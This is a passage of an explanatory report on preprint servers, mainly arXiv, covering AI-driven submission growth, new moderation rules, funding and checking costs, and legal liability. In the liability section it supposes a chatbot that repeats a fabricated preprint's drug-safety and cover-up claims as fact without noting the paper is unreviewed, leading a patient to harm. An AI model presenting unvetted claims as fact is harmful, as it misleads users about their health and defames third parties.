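arXiv's monthly submissions took eight years to double and then only two years to double again. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. The last figure was a record, and those papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about two for every nine papers. On 1 October 2026 arXiv began to limit each submitter to two new papers a month. It received 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

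The moderators Reyes-Galindo interviewed in 2015 already opened the abstracts of only a small share of papers, and moderators now face roughly four times as many papers.

### How much of the growth is due to AI

arXiv lets authors use AI as a tool if they report any significant use, and by signing a paper they take full responsibility for everything in it. Some use a language model to correct their English, others to write code or an entire draft. A count of papers that show signs of AI is therefore not a count of bad papers, and even the first count is hard to get.

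The best-known estimate comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included Ginsparg, studied 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the originals and the rewrites. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its wording was close enough to that of the rewrites.

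Researchers dated an author's adoption of AI from the first abstract flagged as AI-written and compared the author's output with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. Output rose by 36.2 percent among adopters on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN. The smallest rise, 23.7 percent, was among arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The largest, 89.3 percent, was among bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, who probably gained most from help with English.

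These figures depend heavily on how Kusumegi and colleagues dated adoption. If a detector flags each paper with probability p, an author who posts n papers in a month has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of at least one flag. Busy months are therefore more likely to look like the month of adoption. The month just before, which by definition contains no flagged paper, tends to have fewer papers, and the team used it as the baseline for later output.

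Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, show that output would then appear to rise even if AI had no effect. In their simplest example, it appears to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of papers flagged, so a detector that flagged 15 percent of papers at random would produce a rise of about 18 percent. On real arXiv data, the original method gave an average rise of about 43 percent. Flagging abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45 percent, and flagging papers at random gave about 35 percent. The AI detector also produced a rise of about 12 percent in a period before ChatGPT existed.

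In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the problem is real but calculate that it explains only part of the rise. When they made a random detector flag papers as often as the real one did, the real one still showed output about 13 percent higher. They also compared the output of authors flagged in 2023 in the first halves of 2022 and 2024, so that the month of the first flag no longer mattered. Output rose by 17 or 25 percent, depending on how strictly they defined AI assistance, though this comparison has no control group. Their most cautious method gave an increase of about 7 percent.

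The original range of 24 to 89 percent is probably too high, and 7 to 25 percent fits the later tests better. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the increase, since productive authors may take up new tools sooner. Their data also end in mid-2024, before AI models could carry out long research tasks.

They also found in their 2025 paper that, among papers with no sign of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to have passed peer review at a journal or conference, but the relationship was reversed among AI-assisted papers. This result matters more for screening because arXiv's software has long scored papers partly on style. Anyone can now produce polished academic prose in minutes, so a good score is weak evidence that the author understands the subject.

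In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, did not use AI detectors. Contaldi fitted a steady growth rate to arXiv's monthly counts, adjusted for the season and the number of weekdays, and searched for the months in which the rate changed.

Growth in arXiv submissions sped up twice after the pandemic. It first sped up in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, which reflected a boom in AI research. The number of papers outside computer science kept growing at about 8 percent a year until November 2025, close to arXiv's long-run rate of 9 percent. If chatbots helped authors in other fields write faster during those years, the effect was too small to show up in the totals.

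The second change came between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could work for long stretches with little supervision. From December 2025 to September 2026, papers outside computer science ran 17 percent above their earlier trend. Mathematics grew most, from 3,945 arXiv papers in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, not counting papers also listed under computer science. Growth also sped up in theoretical particle physics, but it slowed slightly in experimental particle physics, which needs a particle accelerator. Single-author papers rose by about 70 percent in both mathematics and condensed-matter physics in the first nine months of 2026, compared with the same months of 2025.

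This is the pattern to expect if, in fields where people can do research at a desk, AI agents now do work that once required a collaborator. The evidence is circumstantial, because anything else that affected theoretical fields in early 2026 would look the same. In the one survey available to Contaldi, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular AI coding agent. This fits poorly with the explanation, though a coding tool may be a poor guide to how mathematicians use AI. The counts also don't measure quality, so some of the extra mathematics papers may contain good theorems.

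An AI agent directed by Contaldi took under four hours to gather the data, do the analysis and write the first draft of Contaldi's own paper. Contaldi estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

### Four new rules at arXiv

| Start | Rule | What arXiv checks |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Reviews and position papers in computer science must already have passed peer review | Proof that a journal or conference accepted the paper |
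| 21 January 2026 | People new to a field need an endorsement from an established author in it, even if they have a university email address | Whether someone has vouched for the submitter |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year ban | Signs such as invented references or leftover chatbot messages |
| 1 October 2026 | Each submitter may make two new submissions a month and have three active at once | The number of submissions |

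People often confuse saving moderators' time with keeping false claims out. A monthly cap saves time if it reduces the number of papers, but it turns away true and false papers alike. Checking a clinical trial's data would keep out some false claims but would take far more time than moderators have.

arXiv's rules mostly serve the first aim. None of them requires arXiv to check whether a paper's results are right, and only the rule on reviews requires that anyone else has tried.

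### Reviews and position papers

According to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, arXiv's moderators used to accept review articles, which summarise other people's research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, at their discretion. arXiv ended this practice in computer science with *Attention Authors* (2025), and authors in that field must now show that such a paper has passed peer review. 404 Media reported arXiv as saying that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", and that it was receiving hundreds of reviews. arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

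There was some evidence of a surge. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) collected 10,063 computer science papers posted from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "overview" in their titles, and found a spike after 2022. However, arXiv published no figures showing that AI text was more common in reviews than in other papers.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found that AI text was more common in computer science reviews than in other papers in the field, as arXiv had said. They used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract into reviews (including position papers) and others, then applied two existing detectors. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 43.3 percent of the reviews from 2025 and 23.3 percent of the other papers. The second detector, which estimates AI's share of a whole group of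 papers from the adjectives they use, gave 28.2 and 18.9 percent.

But arXiv posts far more research papers than reviews. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that 26,801 of the non-reviews were AI-generated, almost six times the 4,783 among the reviews. They conclude that the rule "makes little sense" as a way to save moderators' time.

The numbers show that the rule leaves most AI-written papers untouched, but the conclusion is too strong. Moderators also spend time on papers they reject, and Elazar and Antoniak could not get data on rejected papers. arXiv can still do its job if it turns away reviews, but not if it turns away ordinary research papers. Checking for proof of acceptance is also quicker than judging whether a survey is good.

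The absolute figures also need caution, because they are based on abstracts, and many authors ask a chatbot to write only the abstract. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged only 57.9 percent of them.

The rule affects some fields much more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49.2 percent of the papers in arXiv's section on computers and society, but only 2.4 percent in computer vision. Authors can still post these papers once a journal or conference has accepted them, so Elazar and Antoniak overstate the loss when they write that arXiv could censor half of the computers and society section. But a paper may be months old by the time it is accepted. Stanford Libraries have invited Stanford authors to post such papers in the university's repository straight away. Authors at poorer institutions may not have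 that option.

### Endorsement by a person

Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the new endorsement rule as a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions, Library Learning Space reported. People who have already posted in a section do not need an endorsement there.

The rule makes it harder to open an account and immediately post junk. It does not stop established authors from producing papers with AI, and endorsers still do not have to check a paper's results. It also did not prevent the surge in mathematics, which began about two months later. Contaldi counted 8,267 different authors on mathematics papers in September 2025 and 13,536 a year later, and attributes two-thirds of the growth to this increase in authors. Some of the additional authors were probably newcomers who had found an endorser and others had posted before, but the counts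 do not separate the two groups.

Honest researchers outside universities also have to find an endorser, and they may not know anyone to ask. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for a provisional route for people without contacts. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one person's account of a dispute, but the difficulty is easy to believe. A business that sells fake papers may well recruit an endorser more easily than someone working alone.

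### The one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) gives his examples, which include a reference to a paper that does not exist and a leftover chatbot message, such as an offer to revise a summary or an instruction to replace a table's made-up figures with real ones.

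Such evidence is useful because a moderator can recognise it without understanding the science. Nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist, so an invented reference proves carelessness in a way that a doubtful argument does not. Dietterich argues that if authors did not check the model's output, readers "can't trust anything in the paper".

However, the rule catches only careless authors. Someone who checks the references and deletes the chatbot's messages can still report an experiment that never took place. Fabricated patient records like those in the Egyptian ivermectin trial would show none of the signs that Dietterich lists. Authors will also learn from the ban which signs to remove, and better models will leave fewer of them.

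arXiv uses a detection program to identify suspect papers before posting, and readers can file a complaint about any that get through, according to *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI* (CERN Courier, 2026). Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, says the main difficulty is testing detection tools and adding them to a running system, rather than a lack of tools. These tools soon go out of date because AI tools improve and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

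Critics also doubt that arXiv can enforce the rule. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, pointed to a study by Zhenyue Zhao, Ginsparg and others that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. The study's estimates imply that authors will post thousands of papers with such references on arXiv each year. If arXiv tried to punish them all, its staff would have to judge every case and answer the appeals, which could create more work for arXiv even though the rule was meant to relieve its moderators. If it punished only a few, Richardson argues, most authors would have little reason to change.

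Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, supports the ban because science has "a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms". She expects it to hit mainly paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale, and notes that legitimate authors can appeal. But the ban may hit legitimate authors harder. A physicist whose colleagues all read arXiv could lose a lot from a year's exclusion, even if the risk is small. A paper mill can submit the next paper under another customer's name if it can get that person endorsed.

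Some scholars thought a one-year ban too harsh for a first offence, and the penalty can last longer. Dietterich announced that after the ban, arXiv would take an author's papers only after a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them. In July, Sigurðsson described a milder version, in which arXiv requires this in some cases and usually stops after three papers.

Punishing co-authors is harder to defend. arXiv typically holds everyone who agreed to be an author jointly responsible, so a researcher who ran one experiment could lose access because a colleague let a chatbot write the bibliography. arXiv can answer that all authors accept responsibility for the whole paper when they sign it, and that teams would otherwise blame their most junior member. But it does not apply this principle to collaborations of thousands. Sigurðsson says arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find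 and punish the person who submitted the paper, though arXiv might suspend that person too. This is sensible, but it is not obvious why a team of five should be treated so differently.

arXiv treats adding an author's name without permission as serious misconduct and will generally refer it to the institution concerned. Sigurðsson says people with no connection to a large collaboration have sometimes listed it as an author without telling its members.

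### Two papers a month

Before October 2026, moderators could restrict someone who submitted far more papers than a person could plausibly write. Boboris explains that AI has removed this practical limit on output, and calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Rejected papers count towards the cap of two because moderators have to read them too, but papers that an author takes back before arXiv announces them do not.

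Dietterich said in a statement quoted by 404 Media (Gault, 2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This could delay other authors' papers by days or weeks. arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles.

The cap applies to the person who submits a paper and not to the co-authors, so large collaborations can get around it by taking turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the next day. Paper mills can get around it in the same way.

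The cap has not visibly reduced total submissions. They rose by 4 percent from September to October 2026, although both months had the same number of weekdays, and October's total was 52 percent higher than a year before. That total might have been even higher without the cap, but there is no way to measure that.

Contaldi had predicted that the cap would have little effect. In mathematics, only 23.5 percent of the papers from September 2026 had an author who appeared on three or more papers that month. The cap could have affected at most those papers, and probably far fewer, because their authors could still have submitted two each or asked a co-author to submit. Most of the growth came from people with one or two papers, whom the cap does not affect.

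Contaldi's count seems to contradict Dietterich, but both may be right, because Contaldi counted papers that arXiv had posted, while Dietterich was describing low-quality submissions, many of which moderators presumably reject. A few people could waste a lot of moderators' time without adding much to the posted total. If so, the cap may have helped moderators even though submissions rose, and the number of rejections and support tickets would be a better test of the cap than the number of papers.

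The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) attacked the cap the day after it began, in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*. Avasthi mainly objects that arXiv now limits how much science people can share according to how much time its volunteers have. Someone who uses AI agents may get from a question to a result in days, and will reach the limit first. So will a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work, or a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis. Since rejections count toward the cap, a moderator's mistaken rejection uses up half the author's allowance for the month.

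Avasthi argues that if a small group causes the trouble, arXiv should restrict that group. She adds that submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled. But in Contaldi's counts, which include papers cross-listed from other categories, the AI category only doubled between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2026. The counts also show that the recent acceleration came from outside computer science, so a cap on AI papers alone would have missed it. Avasthi's argument for restricting the small group still holds, because arXiv already had the power to limit individual submitters and has not explained why it could not use that power more often.

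Avasthi also objects to arXiv judging a paper's merit before posting it. In its FAQ about the cap, arXiv asks for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared". She thinks preprint servers exist so that authors can decide for themselves whether their work is ready, and that a single figure with its data or a failed experiment can be worth sharing. Richardson says that arXiv's mission is to share papers quickly rather than check them, but that in fields such as AI it has partly taken over the role of journals, and authors can gain status from a paper there.

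arXiv has always refused papers that its moderators thought were of no interest, so judging merit is not new. The rules of 2025 and 2026 make it stricter, and a short negative result could easily look like one of the thin papers arXiv complains about. Such a paper may be perfectly true, while a long and polished one may be false. Screening for substance saves readers' time more reliably than it protects them from error.

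Instead of a cap, Avasthi would have arXiv ask authors for the evidence that real work produces: raw data, code, earlier versions and a record of what AI tools did. Papers with this evidence would go through quickly, and others would wait for a closer look. Software would check whether the methods support the claims and recalculate the statistics from the data.

This proposal would do more to keep out false claims than any of arXiv's four rules. A program that looked for duplicate patients might have caught the Egyptian ivermectin trial before it went online. The proposal suits mathematics less well because a proof has no raw data, although some proofs can be written in a form that a computer can check. The programs would also take time to build, and arXiv would have to test them on real submissions and decide what to do when they wrongly flagged a good paper. The volunteers would need other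 relief in the meantime, which is arXiv's argument for a stopgap.

### Other servers

Boboris writes that open-access repositories of every kind are seeing more submissions per author. The 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues included bioRxiv and SSRN, where adopters' output rose more than on arXiv, though the doubts about how the team dated adoption apply to those figures too.

arXiv's rules do not bind any other server. An author who has used up two submissions, or who is serving a ban, can turn to Preprints.org or OSF Preprints the same day. arXiv's moderators would be spared the work, but the paper would still be public, and an AI tool that searches the web could still find it.

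Some developers have set up separate servers, including aiXiv and AiraXiv, for papers written by AI. These could help readers and AI developers, who would know from the address how a paper was written. They will reduce the load on arXiv only if authors choose them. Authors who hide their use of AI have no reason to, and few others do while a paper on arXiv brings more prestige.

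## Who pays for preprint servers and their checks

arXiv spent about $6.7 million in fiscal year 2025 and added 284,000 papers in the 2025 calendar year, which works out at roughly $24 a paper. That money also has to cover software, storage, user support and the upkeep of millions of older papers. Authors and readers pay nothing, so the checks depend on donations and unpaid work.

### arXiv's income and staff

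arXiv's income fell $297,000 short of its spending in 2025, after another deficit the year before, Science (2026) reported. Cornell University, which ran arXiv until July 2026, helped cover the shortfall and gave a further $819,000 in kind, meaning services rather than money. Research Information puts the annual budget at about $6 million, a figure that probably leaves out Cornell's services.

More than 270 organisations, including library consortia and research institutions, support arXiv through membership fees of $1,000 to $10,000 a year. These fees probably cover much less than 40 percent of arXiv's spending. They would reach that share, about $2.7 million, only if every member paid the maximum, and gifts and membership fees together brought in less than $1.3 million in the year to June 2023. Membership is voluntary, and researchers can use arXiv whether or not their university pays.

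Foundations and government agencies provide much of the rest. The Simons Foundation, a New York charity that funds mathematics and science, has supported arXiv since 2011. Kindora, a database of grants, lists $1,544,180 from the foundation to Cornell in 2025 to modernise arXiv. Price (2025) reported in November that arXiv had announced $7 million in gifts and grants from NASA and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

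Modernisation grants pay for work that arXiv badly needs. Its engineers are moving about three million papers to the cloud and rewriting old code in a newer programming language, according to Physics Today (2026). Better software may eventually help moderators, but the engineers hired to rewrite code do not read submissions.

arXiv's spending has doubled since the year to June 2023, when it came to $3.4 million. Salaries accounted for $2 million of that, and outside lawyers for $344. The number of employees grew more slowly, from 21 in 2023 to 27 in the spring of 2026. If they had dealt with all of September's almost 9,000 support tickets themselves, each would have had more than 300.

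Volunteers do most of the screening. arXiv had 205 moderators in 2023, and its description of the role, *Volunteer Moderators*, now refers to "hundreds of volunteers". The arrangement is cheap because moderators usually act only when something looks wrong.

### Why arXiv left Cornell

arXiv became an independent non-profit on 1 July 2026, partly because Cornell could no longer afford the deficits. The university was tightening its budget as it faced funding cuts and challenges from the Trump administration. Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, the New York campus that housed arXiv, told Physics Today that his campus had been covering arXiv's losses and would not have the money to continue.

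Morrisett also said that some organisations, especially in Europe and Asia, were reluctant to send money to Cornell, an American university, and hope that it would reach arXiv. Some thought that Cornell had too much influence over the server, according to Science. ArXiv had also struggled to hire good software engineers, because universities do not usually pay the salaries they can command.

Boboris (2026) announced in September that the new organisation had raised a further $17.2 million from Simons Foundation International, the trading firm XTX Markets and the Siegel Family Endowment, to be spent over three to five years. That is $3.4 million to $5.7 million a year, or roughly 50 to 85 percent of arXiv's spending in 2025. The money is for general operations and technical development, among other things, and the technical work includes managing AI-generated content. Boboris does not say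 how much is set aside for that.

In May, Ivan Oransky, an adviser to the Simons Foundation, said that arXiv had raised enough to meet its expected needs for its first three years. arXiv received just over 30,000 papers in March and more than 40,000 in September, so that estimate of its needs may already be too low.

arXiv is also not yet independent of its old backers. The Simons Foundation and Cornell founded the new corporation, appointed its first board, and will keep a formal role in it for up to five years. Morrisett told Jones (2026) that arXiv did not expect to introduce user fees, advertisements or sponsored content. Without those, it will have to keep raising money from donors, members and sponsors.

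### bioRxiv and medRxiv

The two main biomedical servers, bioRxiv and medRxiv, have relied even more heavily on one donor, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI). According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which used to run both servers, CZI began supporting bioRxiv in 2017 and medRxiv three years later. One set of CZI grants, worth $6.1 million, was meant to pay for growth until 2024.

Invest in Open Infrastructure, which advises such projects, helped the servers' founders look for other funding. In March 2025 a new non-profit, openRxiv, took over both servers. By then the servers had posted more than 325,000 papers and had over 11 million readers a month, according to Biohub's *Introducing openRxiv*.

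According to infoDOCKET (2025), openRxiv's founders designed it to accept money from many sources so that no single funder could shape its mission. However, it began with a $16 million grant from CZI, according to a Nature report quoted in Slashdot's *Preprint Sites bioRxiv and medRxiv Launch New Era of Independence*. openRxiv is already legally independent, but to become financially independent it will have to find other donors before CZI's money runs out.

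Jonny Coates, who runs a non-profit that promotes open research, doubts that preprint servers' finances are sound. In an April 2026 essay for The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, he writes that CZI has "largely withdrawn" from preprints. He gives no figures, and the claim is hard to reconcile with CZI's $16 million grant a year earlier. CZI may have cut support for other preprint projects, or it may not plan to renew the grant.

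Coates also notes that some servers now ask institutions for money while library budgets shrink. Funders such as the Gates Foundation and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute require the researchers they support to post preprints. These rules add to the servers' work, so the funders have a reason to help pay for it.

### Small servers

Many small servers avoided most technical costs by using the Center for Open Science's OSF platform, until the center began charging for it. Coates writes that several servers closed as a result. Khoo and Karnani (2026) report that the platform's own server, OSF Preprints, posted 7,353 papers in 2025, down from a peak of 21,844. The charges may have contributed to the drop, but OSF and PsyArXiv also stopped accepting submissions for a time because of AI-generated papers, which would have reduced the count.

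engrXiv, an engineering server, depends on contributions of $500 a year from institutions. It turned down about half of its submissions in 2025 after receiving many AI-written papers that looked plausible at a glance, engrXiv (2025) reported. It planned to recruit more volunteers and develop tools to help them. At $500 each, it would take almost 200 contributing institutions to pay for one full-time expert at a cost of $96,000 a year.

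### Servers owned by publishers

The commercial publishers that own SSRN, Research Square and Preprints.org have steadier income. None of them appears to have published accounts showing what it spends on screening preprints.

Coates thinks that publishers are taking over a movement that researchers started, and that researchers are losing control of the servers. Shaun Khoo and Mahesh Karnani, who help run a non-profit that reviews neuroscience preprints, disagree. They point out that SSRN still charges neither authors nor readers and holds more than 1.8 million preprints. The large non-profit servers have also kept growing. bioRxiv posted 11,347 papers in 2017 and nearly 50,000 in 2025.

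They mainly argue that a preprint server has less power over authors than a journal does. Researchers' careers depend on which journals publish them, but few researchers gain much from using a particular preprint server. If one server began charging or went bankrupt, authors could move to another. Anyone can also read a preprint, whoever owns the server.

This is a good answer to the fear that publishers will lock papers away. It does less to settle who will pay for checks, because authors who can move easily can also leave a server that checks strictly. Growth in the number of papers does not show that the non-profits are financially healthy either, since each new paper brings them work but no fee.

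Research Square is an example of how publishers gain from preprint servers. A reader commenting on Khoo and Karnani's article pointed out that authors who submit to any of about 1,500 Springer Nature journals can tick a box to have their manuscript posted on Research Square as well. The server draws attention to papers that Springer Nature may later publish, so the company has a reason to keep the service free. It also has some reason to protect the server's reputation, though not necessarily to spend much on each manuscript before a journal has accepted it.

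The division between commercial and non-profit servers is also less clear than it appears in the argument. According to other comments on the article, bioRxiv and medRxiv pay a commercial company, HighWire, to host them, and ChemRxiv chose the publisher Wiley's platform but kept its non-profit status.

### What closer checking would cost

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that moderators usually glance at a paper's title and abstract. If arXiv instead paid experts to spend ten minutes on each of the 40,363 submissions it received in September 2026, the work would take 6,727 hours that month. At 160 hours per person, that would require 42 full-time experts, more people than arXiv's entire staff.

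The cost is the number of papers times the hours spent on each times the hourly wage. The table uses illustrative wages of $50 and $100 an hour, including taxes and benefits, rather than arXiv's pay rates. At $50 an hour, a full-time post costs $96,000 a year, which is modest for someone with a doctorate in the United States.

| Check | Hours a month | Full-time posts | Yearly cost at $50 an hour | Yearly cost at $100 an hour |
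|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on every arXiv submission | 6,727 | 42 | $4.0 million | $8.1 million |
| One hour on every arXiv submission | 40,363 | 252 | $24.2 million | $48.4 million |
| One hour on 6 percent of arXiv submissions | 2,422 | 15 | $1.5 million | $2.9 million |
| One hour on every paper medRxiv posted in 2020 | 1,173 | 7 | $0.7 million | $1.4 million |

Paying people to check each paper for ten minutes would add 60 percent to arXiv's 2025 spending at the lower wage and 120 percent at the higher one. If the 205 volunteers from 2023 did the work instead, each would need to work about 33 hours a month.

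An expert could read a paper's abstract, skim the methods and look up two or three references in ten minutes. That would probably have been enough to catch the bixonimania papers, but not to find the duplicate patients in the Egyptian ivermectin trial's data. A full peer review takes hours, and reviewing every arXiv paper that way would cost several times the server's budget.

Checking fewer papers more thoroughly looks much more affordable. arXiv held about 6 percent of submissions for a closer look in early 2022, and spending an hour on each paper in that share would cost $1.5 million a year at the lower wage. Choosing the right 6 percent is difficult, since a well-written fraudulent paper may not look suspicious. Checking every medical paper avoids some of this difficulty. An hour on each of the 14,070 papers that medRxiv posted in 2020 would have cost $0.7 million.

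These estimates leave out recruitment, management and appeals. They also assume that arXiv could find the right people. The server has more than 150 subject categories, so 42 full-time employees could not cover them all. It would probably need hundreds of part-time specialists.

Morrisett told Jones that arXiv will have to automate more of its checks because human effort "won't scale" with the amount that AI can produce. Software would be expensive to build and test, but running it on another thousand papers would cost little compared with having experts read them. Experts would still have to deal with the papers it flagged.

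### Who might pay for more

Authors are unlikely to pay willingly. A commenter on Coates's essay who had worked at Axios Review, a service that helped authors find a suitable journal, said many scientists would rather spend a year submitting a paper to one journal after another than pay $250 for help. Even a small fee would be hard on authors without grants. Another commenter asked who finds preprints important enough to their immediate goals to pay for them. AI developers are an obvious candidate.

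So far there is little evidence that AI companies pay much towards preprint servers. *Our Supporters*, arXiv's list of sponsors as of April 2026, includes Google in the gold category and Microsoft Research in the silver one. It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, although Meta trained its first LLaMA model on arXiv papers. The list gives no amounts and does not separate money from contributions in kind, which could include free cloud computing.

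No AI developer is on record as paying arXiv, bioRxiv or medRxiv for access to their papers. Private agreements may exist, and a company missing from a sponsor list may have given money another way. But developers can get most of what they need from arXiv without an agreement. Dubniczky and colleagues paid $37 per 100,000 papers. At that rate, all three million would cost about $1,100, and the money would go to Amazon rather than arXiv.

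In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation committed $15 million in funding and resources for mathematicians to evaluate research produced by AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI pledged $5 million of it. The total is more than twice what arXiv spent in 2025. This shows that AI developers will pay experts to check research when their own models' results are in question, but the programme does not provide general funding for preprint servers.

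### The cost of crawlers

AI developers also burden the sites they copy. In 2025 the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR), an international association, surveyed its members about bots, which are programs that download pages automatically. More than 90 percent of the 66 respondents reported aggressive bots, usually more than once a week and often with slowdowns or outages. The repositories assumed that most of the bots were gathering text for AI, but they could not confirm this because bot operators can hide their identity. Repositories with bot trouble may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

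arXiv's own traffic is enormous. *Hourly Usage Stats* (2026) recorded 42,114,158 connections by 1:33 p.m. on Saturday 30 May 2026, or about 860 a second. arXiv has about five million users a month, so if every one of them had visited that day, they would have averaged eight connections each by early afternoon. Bots probably account for much of the traffic. But opening one page can require several connections, and the count does not separate people from programs, so nobody can use it to calculate what AI developers cost arXiv.

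The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots made up about 35 percent of its page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, which makes those pages cheap to deliver. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which have to come from the main data centres at greater cost. Preprint servers hold many papers with few readers, so crawlers may cause them a similar problem.

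### Selling a service while the papers stay free

Since 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation has offered large companies a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise. Wikipedia's text remains free for anyone to copy, but customers pay for fast, well-organised feeds with guaranteed reliability. Google became a paying customer in 2022. In January 2026 the foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its partners.

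arXiv could offer something similar without owning the papers' copyright. It could charge for rapid updates, clean text, technical support and a guarantee that the service would keep working. A developer whose tool searches for research every day might find this cheaper than running its own crawler and repairing badly converted files. The developer would also get new versions as soon as authors posted them.

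arXiv would have less to sell than Wikimedia does. Wikipedia's articles change constantly, while most papers stay the same after posting, so a company that only wants training text can copy the archive once and then collect the new papers. Wikipedia's text also comes under a licence that allows commercial reuse. Most arXiv papers do not, and arXiv could not sell permission to use them on behalf of their authors.

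The case for asking AI developers to pay is still strong. They build commercial products partly from text that volunteers screen, their crawlers probably add to the servers' bills, and people use their tools to write many of the papers that now take up moderators' time. At the lower wage in the table, even $2 million a year would pay for an hour of work on each of 6 percent of arXiv's submissions, with half a million dollars left over. Whether payment should also give developers a say in screening is a separate question.

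A large payment could make it harder for arXiv to act against a customer's interests. Researchers at AI companies post papers there, and arXiv's rules on AI-written papers affect how people can use the companies' products. There is no evidence that Google or Microsoft has influenced a moderation decision. But some donors worried about Cornell's influence over arXiv, and they could have the same worry about a technology company that paid a third of arXiv's budget. Wikimedia's board has said that Enterprise should bring in no more than 30 percent of the foundation's revenue. The same limit would have been about $2 million for arXiv in 2025.

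Charging could also reduce access. If arXiv blocked crawlers that did not pay, university researchers and volunteer groups such as EleutherAI might lose data that large companies could easily afford. arXiv could exempt non-commercial users, though it would then need staff to decide who qualified.

Developers who refused to pay could keep using old copies, like the one used for Olmo 3, which lack later withdrawal notices. A server that sells faster or more convenient access should therefore still provide withdrawal notices for free. If only paying customers received them, other AI tools would be more likely to repeat claims that the papers' authors had abandoned.

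## Who is legally liable when a false preprint reaches an AI answer

A server or an AI developer that expected to pay damages for false papers would have a financial reason to check them. As of December 2026, no court has ruled on a preprint repeated by an AI system, so any estimate of the risk has to rely on statutes and on cases about books, newspapers, websites and chatbots.

Suppose a researcher submits a preprint about Tarvexin, a hypothetical blood-pressure drug. The researcher has made up the data and claims that the drug causes liver failure and that its manufacturer hid the deaths. The server screens the paper lightly and posts it. A patient then asks a chatbot whether Tarvexin is safe. The chatbot searches the web, finds the preprint and states both claims as fact, without mentioning that nobody has reviewed the paper. The patient stops taking the drug and has a stroke, and the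 manufacturer loses sales.

The patient would sue over the injury, and the manufacturer would sue for defamation, meaning a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Both would first have to show where the answer came from, which was hard to do for bixonimania. A log of the pages the chatbot opened would usually identify the source, but the developer holds that log. If the model learned the claim in training instead, probably nobody could trace it to one paper.

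### The author

In the United States, a well-known company that sues for defamation usually has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the person responsible knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An author who invented the data knew the statement was false.

Honest authors who turn out to be wrong are much safer. In ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics (2013), the maker of a drug for premature babies sued over a journal article that reported more deaths among babies given its drug than among those given a competitor's. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because it treated conclusions about an unsettled scientific question as closer to opinion than to fact, as long as the authors had not faked their data and had described their methods accurately. That article had passed peer review, so a claimant could argue that preprint authors deserve less protection.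 The ruling would not protect the accusation that Tarvexin's manufacturer hid deaths, because that is plainly a claim of fact.

Defamation law in England and Wales treats preprints and journal articles differently. Section 6 of the *Defamation Act 2013* protects a statement on a scientific matter in a scientific or academic journal if the journal's editor and at least one expert independently reviewed its merit before publication. Screening by a preprint server does not meet these conditions, so a preprint's author has to rely on the general defences: that the statement was true, that it was an honest opinion, or that the author reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. These defences would not help someone who faked the data. The manufacturer would have to show that the paper had caused or was likely to cause it serious financial loss.

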